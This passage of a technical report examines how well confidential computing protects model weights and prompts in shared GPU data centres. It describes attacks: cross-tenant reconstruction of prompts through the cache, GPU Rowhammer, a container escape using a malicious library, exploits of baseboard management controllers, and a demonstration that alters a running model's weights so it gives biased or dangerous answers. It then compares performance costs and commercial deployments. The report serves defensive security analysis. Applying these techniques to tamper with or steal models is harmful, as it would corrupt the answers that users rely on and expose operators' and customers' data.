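The scheduler also decides which tenants share a processor. Kaiser describes TDXRay, a 2026 attack in which one tenant reconstructed, word for word, a prompt inside another tenant's TDX confidential VM on the same processor. Before a language model can use text, a program called a tokenizer looks up pieces of it in a table and replaces them with integers. Memory encryption hides the table's contents but not which parts the tokenizer reads, and the attacker could follow those reads through the cache the two tenants shared. The VM's encryption and attestation worked as intended during the attack. Kaiser's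 slides give no success rate, so they don't show how reliably the attack would work on a busy server.

For training, the data owner can avoid this leak by converting its text to integers on its own machines before encrypting it. An inference service usually has to convert users' prompts on the server, so it stays exposed whenever another tenant shares the processor.

The operator can also interrupt the job. If the eight servers run synchronously, deleting one pod stops all of them, and the job has to resume from its last checkpoint. Attestation can't prevent this, but a provider that keeps its own record of interruptions can notice a pattern.

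### What encrypted files reveal

On shared storage, another tenant who gets past the access permissions finds only ciphertext. The operator sees the same ciphertext plus every read and write. It can count 5,961 chunks of 64 MiB and work out that the model takes about 400 GB. The provider could hide the exact size by adding meaningless chunks, but padding the model to 512 GB would add 28% to the storage and the upload.

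The pattern of reads can reveal more than the sizes do. If several hospitals contribute records in separate files, the operator can count how often the job reads each file and learn whose data the developer uses most. Loading the whole data set into the VM's encrypted memory at the start would hide later reads from the storage system, if the data fits.

### Why traffic between servers is hard to protect

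AI clusters move data between servers by remote direct memory access (RDMA). A network card in one server reads the data from memory, and a card in the other server writes it into memory there. The processors set up the transfer but don't handle the data. In the fastest version, the cards read and write GPU memory directly. This saves a lot of time, but it bypasses the processor, where software would normally encrypt the data.

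The traffic between servers is very sensitive. In one common training method, each server stores a share of the weights and fetches the rest from the others as it needs them. The servers also exchange gradients, the corrections to the weights that the job calculates from the training records. Someone who could read all this traffic would get the model without accessing the encrypted files.

In confidential-computing mode, the firewall that keeps the host out of GPU memory should keep out an ordinary network card too. The data then has to take a longer route:

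1. The sending GPU encrypts the data into the staging buffer.
2. The confidential VM decrypts it and encrypts it again under a key it shares with the VM on the other server.
3. The network cards transfer the ciphertext.
4. The receiving VM decrypts it and encrypts it for its own GPU.
5. The receiving GPU decrypts it.

The processors carry out four of the six encryption and decryption operations. A server with eight 400-gigabit network cards can send 400 GB a second. If one processor core can encrypt or decrypt 5 GB a second, step 2 alone would occupy 160 cores at full speed.

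Network hardware offers partial protection. InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI clusters, divides tenants into partitions, and each packet carries its partition's number. This keeps equipment that hasn't been tampered with from delivering packets to the wrong tenant, but it doesn't encrypt them. Attackers can also target the software that manages the network. *NVIDIA Releases Security Fixes for UFM Enterprise and DGX Spark* (Do Son, 2026) reports that NVIDIA fixed several flaws in August in Unified Fabric Manager, its program for this.

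Some network cards can encrypt traffic themselves, which protects it from anyone tapping a cable or controlling a switch. But the card handles the data unencrypted first, and the operator owns the card, so the provider would need attestation for the card as well as the GPU. The TDISP standard allows this in principle because it applies to PCIe devices in general.

Current support looks limited. Kaiser still listed the network as not covered in June 2026, and the guest kernel in NVIDIA's container architecture is too old for TDISP. Until an operator can show that attested cards work, the provider has to assume that fast direct transfers expose the data to the operator.

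Inference can avoid the problem because the 400 GB model fits inside one server. The 64-GPU training job is too large for one B200 server, but it would fit in one Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, where NVIDIA says every link among the 72 GPUs is encrypted. Only storage and control traffic would then have to leave the rack.

Perfect encryption would still leave the volume of traffic visible. During training, weights often take two bytes per parameter, so the 397 billion parameters occupy 794 GB. If each of the eight servers stores an eighth of them, every pass through the model brings at least

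7/8 × 794 GB ≈ 695 GB

into each server. The operator can read that figure from the counters on its switches and reverse the calculation to estimate the number of parameters. From the timing of the bursts, it can work out how long each training step takes. An operator that trains its own models would probably find both numbers useful.

### Whole GPUs, partitions and time-sharing

Operators can divide GPUs among tenants in several ways, but confidential-computing mode supports only the simplest.

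| Arrangement | What each tenant gets | What tenants share | In confidential-computing mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole GPUs | One or more complete GPUs | The server, if it has other tenants | Supported |
| Partitions | A fixed part of one GPU's computing units and memory | The chip, its power supply and its link to the processor | Not supported |
| Time-sharing | Turns on the same GPU | Nearly everything, including the memory chips | Not supported |

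Time-sharing is the riskiest of these because the tenants' data sits in the same memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory so often that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows, which may hold another tenant's data. *GPUThor* (2026), by researchers at the University of Toronto, considers an attacker with no special privileges who either shares a cloud GPU with the victim or runs untrusted code on a single-tenant machine.

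The memory chips try to prevent Rowhammer by refreshing rows near the ones a program accesses heavily. Attackers overwhelm this defence by accessing decoy rows. According to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), earlier GPU attacks accessed the decoys about as often as the rows next to the victim row, whereas GPUThor concentrates its accesses on the rows next to the victim. The team hammered four memory banks for 24 hours each on four models of workstation card. With error correction off, it flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte, compared with 16 in its first attack.

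NVIDIA had recommended error correction as the remedy. On these cards, it repairs one flipped bit in a protected chunk and detects two, but it can mistake three flips for one and change the wrong bit. With error correction on, the team hammered one bank of an RTX A6000 for a day and caused one silent error and 11 that the card detected but could not repair. Each of the 11 stopped every program on the card until a reset. The team also used flipped bits to gain root access to the host.

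GPUThor is a strong argument against time-sharing but weak evidence about the provider's B200s, because all four cards use GDDR6 memory and the B200 uses HBM. GPUHammer, the earlier attack, produced no observed bit flips on an A100 with HBM, and *GPUBreach* (2026) says that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on server GPUs with HBM. This does not prove that HBM is safe, and *GPUBreach* notes that an NVIDIA notice lists Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that may be affected. In confidential-computing mode, though, no other tenant can run a program on the provider's GPU.

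*GPUBreach* found two cloud companies renting out workstation cards with error correction, the basic defence, off by default. It attributes this to the overhead, which is up to 10% of speed and 6% of memory. According to CyberInsider, the GPUThor researchers told NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and AWS about their work in April 2026 but kept it private until August, so the cloud companies' customers learned of it months later.

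Giving each tenant whole GPUs doesn't protect the others if one tenant can escape from its container. In July 2025, the security firm Wiz disclosed a flaw that allowed this in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, the software that makes GPUs available inside containers. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host as root. The helper accepted environment variables from the container's image, including one that tells Linux to load a chosen library before any others. With a three-line Dockerfile, an attacker could build an image that included a malicious library and set this variable. The helper would then run the library with full control of the host. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10, and NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit.

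On a server with ordinary containers, this flaw would expose every tenant's weights. If a neighbour uses a confidential VM, the flaw enables attacks on it that require control of the host, as does the Kata flaw that let a tenant take over the host.

### Management controllers and changes to a running model

Every server has a maintenance computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), that works even when the server is off. A provider can lock down its container completely and still depend on the BMC. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and wrote nine working exploits. In work from 2019, researchers read a server's main memory through its BMC, according to slides from the security conference Black Hat (2026).

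Researchers are still finding flaws in BMCs. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen in August 2026, in products from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. runZero's scans found 86,000 BMCs that anyone on the internet could reach. In September, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) described ways to bypass the login in OpenBMC, which is open-source BMC firmware. In June 2025, CISA added CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in widely used BMC firmware, to its list of vulnerabilities exploited in real attacks.

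GBHackers (2025) describes a flaw that let a BMC administrator take over the separate controller that manages NVIDIA's GPUs, and reports that NVIDIA warned this could lead to the theft of weights and training data. Confidential-computing mode should prevent such direct theft because it limits what the BMC can read from the GPU. But an attacker can still use the BMC to install old firmware, which the attack on AMD's Milan chips requires.

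An attacker in this position might prefer to change the model rather than copy it. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration, prepared with NVIDIA, in which researchers altered a model's weights in the memory of a running server. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents this as an attack that ordinary security tools do not detect. One altered model gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. According to a Taiwanese news report, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), the attack takes less than a minute and users notice nothing.

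International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the report behind the demonstration on a gap between checking a model and running it. The provider's program checks the tag of every chunk as it loads the weights, but nothing checks the weights again once they are in memory. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes an example that would be harder to spot than bad medical advice: a coding model slightly biased towards weak certificate checks or unsafe software packages.

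Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, a Turkish account of CNN's report, explains that the attack works only if the attacker has access to the BMC or to the data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors, and certain protections are off. An attacker who controls the DPU can read and change code and data in the server's memory. Two outside experts who reviewed the work for CNN found it credible. According to 何, NVIDIA replied that strong memory-access protections block this route.

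A confidential VM should be one of those protections. A DPU has no more access to the VM's private memory than the GPU does, so it would reach only the staging buffers, where any change to the ciphertext invalidates an authentication tag. The demonstration therefore applies mainly to servers without confidential computing. It also gives model providers a second reason to want confidential computing, since a provider whose weights are public might not fear theft but would still be harmed if an operator changed its model's answers.

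### Logs and metrics

Operators collect measurements from every GPU to find faults and bill tenants, and outsiders can sometimes reach the systems that do this. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) reports a flaw in DCGM Exporter, NVIDIA's program for publishing GPU metrics, that let anyone crash it without logging in. The program was exposed to attack on hundreds of GPU servers. Such a crash reveals no weights, but it could leave the operator's staff without GPU metrics while an attacker did something else.

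The model provider can see little of this. NVIDIA does not give it access to the platform's operational logs, which is sensible when the data owner controls the servers. In a shared centre, however, the provider must request the records that would show tampering from the party it has most reason to suspect.

| Where | Encryption hides | The operator still sees | What would reduce the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
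| Stored weights | Their values | Total size and time of upload | Padding |
| Training records | Their contents | Which files the job reads, and how often | Loading everything at the start |
| Checkpoints | The state of the model | Size and frequency | Padding and a fixed schedule |
| Network | The data in transit | Volume, timing and which servers communicate | Constant dummy traffic |
| GPUs | Memory and commands | Power use and running time | Very little, as the operator supplies the electricity |
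| Key requests | The key | When a container starts or restarts | Very little, as the operator starts the containers |

The size of a checkpoint reveals as much as network traffic does. A checkpoint from which training can resume often holds three four-byte numbers per parameter, or about 4.8 TB for this model. Dummy traffic would disguise the network pattern, but it would use bandwidth that the job needs. Most providers will probably accept these leaks. A rival learns roughly how large the model is and how long it trained, which is commercially valuable but far less so than the weights.

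### Handing a GPU to the next tenant

When the job ends, the operator gives its GPUs to somebody else, who might be able to read any data left behind. ITPro's *GPU memory vulnerability could allow hackers to access LLM responses* describes LeftoverLocals, a flaw of this kind in GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination. Those chips did not clear a small, fast memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there, including parts of a language model's answers. On the provider's GPUs, the wipe at reset guards against data being left in the protected memory.

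Firmware is harder to clean, and the provider must guard against the previous tenant as well as the next one. In 2019, researchers found a way to plant malicious code in a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) that remained after the customer left. Eclypsium, which named such an implant Cloudborne, says it survives a new operating system and a hypervisor reset. The risk is greatest when tenants rent bare servers and can reach the BMC from their own software.

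Attestation covers the firmware of the processor and the GPU but, in the scheme as described, not that of the BMC or an ordinary network card. Kaiser recommends naming a verifier for every shared resource and treating any resource without one as a remaining risk. In a shared centre, the operator is usually the only verifier for the BMC. The provider can ask for fresh BMC firmware and a full power cycle before each rental and require signed records of both, but it has to trust whoever signs them.

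### Batch-scheduled and Chinese centres

Many research computing centres use a batch scheduler such as Slurm instead of Kubernetes. A researcher submits a script specifying how many GPUs the job needs and for how long. Slurm queues the job and, when enough servers are free, starts the program directly on their operating systems under the researcher's account. Containers in these centres mainly package software and don't prevent the centre's staff from reading a job's memory. By default, users can also list each other's jobs and see the job names, sizes and running times, though the centre can turn this off.

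The scheme doesn't depend on Kubernetes, because a key broker needs only valid evidence. A centre could have Slurm start a confidential VM for each job, assign whole GPUs to it, and let the VM request the key. The job script is normally in the user's directory on shared storage, where an administrator could add a line that copies the decrypted weights. So the provider would have to put the script inside the measured image or include its hash in the evidence.

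Queues also cause problems. While a job waits for days, the provider may remove the server's firmware version from the approved list. When the job starts, perhaps at three in the morning, the broker would refuse the key and the researcher would lose the place in the queue. Short jobs also mean frequent handovers. Eclypsium lists checking firmware between tasks on shared machines among the difficulties of securing high-performance computing, and a full power cycle after every ten-minute job would waste much of the centre's time.

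Companies and local governments in China have built "intelligent computing centres", AI data centres that often use Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend. NVIDIA's protection mode and certificates are of no use on those chips. Part of the scheme could carry over, since the key-broker protocol has a type for CSV, the confidential-VM technology of the Chinese processor maker Hygon. The accelerators are harder to protect. Ascend-CC ran on a single 32 GB chip, and the training job's 4.8 TB of weights and optimiser data would need at least 149 of them. A provider considering such a centre should ask which evidence the accelerators can sign and who holds the root certificate. If they can't sign any, encryption protects the weights only until the job loads them.

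### What one tenant per server solves and costs

Kaiser counts 39 named attacks and catalogued flaws since 2023 across seven shared layers, from the Kubernetes control plane down to the cache, although the counts on the slide that lists them by layer add up to 37. He argues that only separate hardware can protect tenants who distrust each other, and recommends giving each tenant its own servers and control plane.

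Separate servers stop the attacks that need a neighbour, such as TDXRay, and a separate control plane limits the damage from a leaked credential. But many of the attacks Kaiser lists don't need a neighbour. TEE.fail requires an interposer and control of the host. In BadAML, also on his list, the host gives the VM small programs through ACPI, the standard interface by which a computer describes its hardware to an operating system. The guest's kernel runs these programs, which change the VM's private memory while its attestation stays valid. Kaiser says the operator needs only the hypervisor's command line for this. He names physical access as the one risk left on a dedicated server. That is too optimistic for a provider that distrusts its operator, because BadAML, Mior and Skyfall all work through the host's software or firmware.

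The cost depends mostly on the size of the model. A server with eight B200s has 1,464 GB of GPU memory. The 400 GB model needs three GPUs, so the provider can run two copies and leave two GPUs for other work. Since a protected VM with several GPUs must take the whole server anyway, exclusive use adds little to the bill. A provider with an 8 GB model needs only one GPU but would pay for seven others that it may not use. A control plane for each tenant requires more machines and staff time, and the operator can no longer lend one tenant's idle servers to another.

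Exclusive use of a cluster may cost the largest customers almost nothing extra. Anthropic, for example, rents the whole of Colossus 1 and can presumably keep its GPUs busy. It has no other tenants there who could attack it, but SpaceX still controls the building, the management controllers and the firmware, unless the contract provides otherwise.

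## What the protection costs in speed

A provider that rents whole servers also loses some of their speed when it turns the protection on. Calculations barely slow down. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) timed large matrix multiplications on a B300, a newer version of the B200, and found that they ran at 99.8% of their unprotected speed. The delays come when data or commands pass between the processor and a GPU, or between GPUs. The loss can range from almost nothing for a service that rarely does this to half the speed for one that does it constantly.

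### One server with protection on and off

Asad and Grunseid ran each test twice on a server with eight B200s and Intel processors, using a virtual machine with the same disks and GPUs both times. In one run, the machine was a TDX confidential VM and the GPUs were in confidential-computing mode. In the other, both protections were off. They restarted the server between runs because a previous test could leave a GPU in a state that slowed the next one. An early test without this precaution had shown a 16% loss for a workload that actually loses 2%.

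The main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, answering 32 requests at a time. Each request had 1,024 tokens (word fragments) of input and 2,048 of output. The table shows how much protection reduced speed in this test and several others.

| Test | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Serving, patched software | 1 | Mostly around 1% of throughput or less, 6.5% at worst |
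| Serving, unmodified software | 1 | 34 to 39% of throughput |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7, patched software | 4 | 1.5% of throughput |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7, patched software | 8 | About 3% of throughput |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% more time per step |
| Training the same model with 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% more time per step |
| Training a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token | 8 | 11% more time per step |

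In their summary, Asad and Grunseid say protection makes training 10 to 13% slower, but that range leaves out 8-bit training. The 8-bit case matters little in practice, because training this model in 8-bit was slower than in 16-bit even without protection.

The authors' company, Confidential.ai, sells confidential computing. All their figures come from one server, and they trained the company's own models, so outsiders cannot repeat those runs exactly. They also did not measure how long it takes to complete attestation or start a confidential VM.

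### Twelve microseconds for every command

The processor sends a GPU commands, each of which starts one calculation. Asad and Grunseid found that a command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because a protected command has to cross an encrypted channel. The extra 12 microseconds add up because producing a single token can take hundreds of commands.

To isolate this delay, they wrote a small program that imitates a language model producing text. Each step needed about 181 commands. When the program sent them one by one, a step took 2,644 microseconds without protection and 6,358 with it, or 2.41 times as long. They then recorded the whole step as a CUDA graph, a stored sequence that the GPU can replay after a single command. The times fell to 2,500 microseconds without protection and 2,589 with it, or 1.04 times as long.

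The delay of 12 microseconds per command explains only part of the gap. Over 181 commands it adds about 2,170 microseconds, but the measured gap was 3,714. The estimate is closer for vLLM, a widely used serving program that records its graph in pieces and still sends about 185 commands per step. With eight requests at a time, protection added 2.28 milliseconds to each step, close to 185 times 12 microseconds, and cut throughput by a third. The loss shrinks when the server handles more requests together, because the same commands then serve all of them.

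Twelve microseconds is also a minimum. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per command on a machine with eight protected GPUs. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found much the same on B300s, where commands took 3.5 times as long with protection on and the delay jumped when a VM had more than one GPU. On the older H200, commands took only about twice as long.

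Poorly configured software adds a second delay. After each step, the GPU copies the token it has chosen back to the processor. A serving program normally prepares the next step during this copy, but in confidential-computing mode it has to wait for the copy to finish. In the 34 to 39% case, the share of time the GPU was busy fell from 74% to 57% under the heaviest load. The patch moves the copy to a separate thread so the main program can continue. It cut the time per token on one protected GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the unprotected speed.

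Protection can increase the energy used per token even as it lowers the GPU's power draw by leaving it idle more often. In the heaviest unpatched test, power fell from 687 to 543 watts while output fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens a second, so each token took about 29% more energy. Asad and Grunseid conclude that protection does not increase energy use, but this is true only of power.

Yin and Wang traced nearly all of a 26% loss of speed on a B300 to 1,138 small copies, each of which took about 1.4 milliseconds instead of 0.03. They rejected slow commands as an explanation because switching off CUDA graphs slowed the protected and unprotected servers equally. But two other teams timed the commands directly and found them 3.5 times slower with protection on. The share of the total loss due to slow commands probably depends on the serving program.

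Changing one setting recovered much of the loss. When Yin and Wang made vLLM finish each step before preparing the next, the protected server's output rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second. An unprotected server with the same setting produced 4,153, so they put the remaining loss at about 1%. But nobody would run an unprotected server that way, because it produces 4,522 with its normal setting. The protected server is still 9% slower than that.

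### Exchanges between GPUs

A model split over several GPUs has to combine their partial results many times per token. B200s encrypt the NVLink traffic that carries these results. Asad and Grunseid measured 11 to 18% less bandwidth for bulk copies, and a very short write took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. They report a 10% loss for the operation that adds up the results from all the GPUs, but their figures of 156 and 185 GB/s give 16%.

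The exchanges are largest while the model reads the prompt, and the GPUs have to wait for them. Longer answers spread that delay over more tokens. In single runs on eight GPUs, the loss in speed fell from 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens to 1.1% for answers of 2,048. Splitting the model across fewer GPUs also helps. MiniMax-M2.7 produced 94% as much text on four protected GPUs as on eight, so a provider with eight would produce more text by running two copies on four GPUs each.

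Asad and Grunseid attribute this slowdown to encryption and treat it as a hardware limit. Verma and Drean's measurements cast doubt on that. They found a fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per small exchange on Blackwell GPUs, but also 9 to 13 microseconds on Hopper, which does not encrypt NVLink traffic. They suspect the delay comes from the GPU's firmware setting up each exchange. If so, NVIDIA might be able to shorten it, but a model provider could not. Blackwell also loses multicast, a feature that lets the switches between the GPUs do some of the adding, because NVIDIA no longer trusts the switches with readable data.

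Two sets of tests used the 397-billion-parameter model from the running case. On eight B200s with answers of only 256 tokens, Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 11.1% for prompts of about 4,000 tokens and 1.9% for prompts of about 32,000. They had arranged the model so that the GPUs needed fewer exchanges. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports losses of 1.0 to 7.5% on B300s with answers of 1,024 tokens. Two of its 14 tests reached the 98% of normal performance advertised in the subtitle. At a 5% loss, 20 rented servers would do the work of 19, which seems a modest price for protecting valuable weights.

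### Loading the 400 GB model

Divided evenly among eight B200s, the model puts 50 GB on each. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s for large encrypted transfers to one GPU. Each GPU has its own encrypted session, so all eight can load at the same time:

50 GB ÷ 10 GB/s = 5 seconds

Without protection, the same transfer would take about one second at the 51.6 GB/s they measured. Elsewhere they give the protected speed as 3.5 GB/s, at which the transfer would take 14 seconds. Even 14 seconds hardly matters to a service that runs for weeks. The 10 GB/s figure is also not a firm limit, since Yin and Wang reached 34 GB/s on a B300 by having several programs transfer data at once.

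The server also has to read the files from storage and decrypt the provider's 5,961 chunks. One processor core can decrypt at most about 13.9 GB/s with AES-GCM, so it would need 29 seconds for the whole model, and eight cores would need less than four seconds. Reading the model from storage at 10 GB/s would take 40 seconds.

Ordinary loading software can be far slower than any of these. *The Serialized Bridge* reports that loading a 59 GiB model onto one protected GPU took 287 seconds with vLLM's default loader and 8.4 seconds with the paper's own loader, designed for this mode. At the default loader's rate, 50 GB would take almost four minutes even if all eight GPUs loaded at once. The paper calls this a 34-fold slowdown, but protection was on in both measurements. It gives no time for the default loader without protection, so the figure shows how much a better loader helps but not how much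 of the delay protection causes.

Slow loading is a bigger problem for a provider that keeps swapping models in and out of a GPU. In that situation, *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) found that throughput was 45 to 70% higher without protection, mainly because loading each protected model requires encryption and decryption. Slow loading also affects research centres with short jobs, where a load of almost four minutes would use up a large part of a ten-minute slot.

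### Why tests on older hardware gave different figures

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured two kinds of TEE. They ran Llama 2 models on Intel processors without a GPU, and also ran the smallest model on an H100. Intel provided hardware and some funding.

On a single processor chip, TDX reduced speed by 5.5 to 10.7%. This differs from the B200 results partly because the processor encrypts its main memory, so the weights must be decrypted whenever the processor fetches them from there. The B200 keeps the weights in its own memory, which NVIDIA does not claim to encrypt. The baselines also differ, as Chrapek and colleagues compared TDX with a program running directly on the machine, whereas Asad and Grunseid used an ordinary VM. Against an ordinary VM, TDX reduced speed by 3.0 to 7.0%. With two processor chips, the loss rose to between 12 and 24%,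 because the link between the chips is encrypted and TDX ignored instructions about which chip's memory to use.

On the H100, the loss was 4 to 8%, well above the best result for one B200 but far below the worst. The model fitted on one GPU, so there were no exchanges between GPUs. The H100 is also slower, so a fixed delay takes up a smaller part of each step. Yin and Wang saw this difference between generations directly when they prepared the next step early. On an H200, this gained 10% without protection and nothing with it. On a B300 with protection, it slowed the server down.

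The H100 comparison was less controlled than the one on B200s because Chrapek and colleagues rented two types of machine from Microsoft's Azure, one confidential and one not. Part of the gap could come from other differences between the machines. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses on one H100 in Google's cloud. They report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, calculated as a percentage of the protected speed. As a percentage of the unprotected speed, which the other studies use, the losses are 15% and 17%. They did not tune the software or look for the cause, and they advise reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

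### Have independent teams confirmed the low figures?

The best results come from companies with a commercial interest in the technology. NVIDIA makes the GPUs, Yin and Wang work for Phala, and Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells access to models running in TEEs. However, the last two teams also published unfavourable results. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6, a very large model, on eight B300s with unmodified vLLM. Protection increased the delay between tokens by 118% with one request at a time, and by 49% with 32 requests and long prompts. With serving programs that NVIDIA had adapted, the increase could be as small as 1%, even for larger models. Most of these figures come from single runs.

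That supports the main study's claim that the slowdown on one GPU depends mostly on software. The 3% figure for eight GPUs has less support. The closest evidence comes from NVIDIA's tests, which used the same family of patches. A provider should therefore test its own model with the software it plans to run, during both busy and quiet periods.

### Training on one server and on several

Verma and Drean measured larger losses in training than Asad and Grunseid did. Fine-tuning all the weights of Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s lost 21% of throughput, so each step took about 27% longer. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the loss was 30%. LoRA does less calculation per step but needs nearly as much coordination, so the fixed delays take a larger share of the time. On eight H200s, a 31-billion-parameter model lost 18% with full fine-tuning and 32% with LoRA. The two teams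 used different models and training software, and neither study shows which of these explains the gap between their results.

Both results are far better than an earlier estimate. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for one version of GPT-2. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for this use, so the team imitated the encryption with programs running on the GPUs' computing cores. Blackwell has dedicated hardware for the encryption, and measurements on real servers have replaced these figures. It still makes sense to send the gradients in fewer, larger batches, which cut the GPT-2 slowdown to about three times and should also reduce the time lost to the fixed delay per exchange that Verma and Drean later measured.

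Nobody appears to have published measurements of a training run across several protected servers. Asad and Grunseid did not test one, but they confirm that confidential-computing mode blocks direct transfers between network cards and GPU memory. According to earlier work cited by Chrapek and colleagues, this limits transfers between machines to 3 GB/s, compared with 40 GB/s without protection.

In the 64-GPU fine-tuning job, each server has to receive at least 695 GB for every pass through the model. This takes less than two seconds at the full 400 GB/s of its eight network cards, but would take 29 seconds if each of its eight GPUs could receive only 3 GB/s. The 3 GB/s limit comes from older machines with one GPU each, and a training program can reduce the delay by calculating while it waits for data. Even so, a provider cannot assume that the 10 to 13% measured on one server will hold for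 eight servers.

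## Deployments, outside tests and expert surveys

Companies sell confidential inference despite the loss of speed on a single server. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of research on confidential computing for AI agents, calls protected inference a common starting point. One of its examples is TEEChat, which runs private chats in Azure's confidential VMs and lost almost no speed with models of more than 30 billion parameters. Most such services hide a customer's prompts from the company that runs the model, whereas the provider of the 400 GB model wants to hide its weights from whoever controls the machines.

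### Keeping prompts from the model provider

On 16 September 2026, Cohere began offering confidential computing in Model Vault, its service for dedicated deployments of Cohere models. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* that the service combines a TDX or SEV-SNP confidential VM with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential-computing mode, at no extra charge. The prompt arrives encrypted, and the answer leaves encrypted under keys that only the customer has. Cohere says that neither its own staff nor the cloud company can read any of the data while it is being processed.

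Every answer comes with an attestation report. Cohere registers its reference values with Intel's attestation service, which checks each confidential VM against them at start-up. A match shows that the VM is running the software Cohere registered, but it doesn't show whether that software logs prompts. Customers have to trust Cohere about what the software does with their data until the company publishes the full serving software, which it plans to do so that outside auditors can check.

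Kerner found it unclear whether the check happens once at start-up or for every request. The difference matters for relay attacks, because a report made at start-up cannot show which machine answered a later prompt unless the customer's encrypted connection is tied to that report.

The same hardware should also hide Cohere's weights from the cloud company. But Cohere chooses the cloud and writes the software, so it faces less risk than a provider that sends its model to a customer's building.

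### Closed models in the customer's building

On 2 December 2026, AWS and Anthropic announced that customers could run Claude models in their own data centres for the first time. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) explains that AWS installs and operates the equipment, called an AI Factory, while the customer supplies space and power. The equipment serves only that customer or a group the customer chooses, such as the agencies of one government. OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

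Anthropic has a commercial reason to accept the risk. Companies increasingly choose open models because they can run them on their own hardware, according to a Ukrainian report on the launch (Сизов, 2026, *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*). AI Factories let a closed model compete for those customers.

Amazon says that AWS meets the security requirements Anthropic set, and that Nitro v7, the latest version of Amazon's own security hardware, gives operators no access to data on the NVIDIA GPUs or on Amazon's Trainium chips. Сизов reports Amazon's claim that Nitro v7 is one reason Anthropic agreed to the arrangement. In these accounts, the protection mainly benefits the customer, because neither AWS nor Anthropic can see the customer's prompts, answers or files. Amazon's claim about operators does not establish whether the weights arrive encrypted, who holds their key,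 or what a customer's technician could do with an opened server.

The customer owns the building but does not run the servers, whereas the operator of the shared centre does both. This separation should help protect the weights, because the interposer attacks on Intel and AMD servers required control of the host's software as well as physical access. A dishonest customer would therefore also have to break into AWS's systems or recruit someone there. Anthropic has to trust AWS, as it already does when Claude runs in AWS's ordinary cloud. The customer still depends on both companies, as Cornelißen (2026) argues in *Claude on-premises*.

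It is too early to say that any customer is using Claude on-premises through Amazon. Amazon writes that the Turkish bank Akbank, Petrobras and Forlex are "looking to" bring Claude on-premises. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, writes that Akbank is already using it for customer support and risk management. Amazon's wording is probably the better guide because it is more cautious and Amazon installs the machines.

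### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, has published an open standard for protecting a developer's model weights on someone else's hardware. Without such protection, once the weights leave its data centre, the developer can use a contract to limit their use but has no technical way to enforce it (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). OPAQUE's Imran Siddique told Pogorelec that today's confidential AI protects the customer from the model, whereas "WCM protects the model from the customer."

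The Weight Custody Manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and states the conditions for decrypting them. Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that these conditions include the measurements of approved serving software and the evidence that the hardware must supply. The builder and the custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign the manifest. In a shared centre, the custodian would have to be someone other than the operator.

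The exchange between container and broker resembles Trustee's, but the broker also needs the applicable manifest specified in advance. Otherwise a thief could write and sign a permissive manifest and present it with the request.

Under the standard, permission also expires unless the container renews it at a set interval. A container that fails to renew must stop serving and erase its key. This formalises the idea of hourly approval and is just as weak against an attacker who controls the container. Siddique also warns that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that the key is gone from memory.

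In Siddique's public demonstration, a program requests the key twice. The broker releases it when the program presents the approved measurement and refuses when the measurement is different. The demonstration runs entirely as ordinary software, uses invented evidence and a placeholder key, and loads no model.

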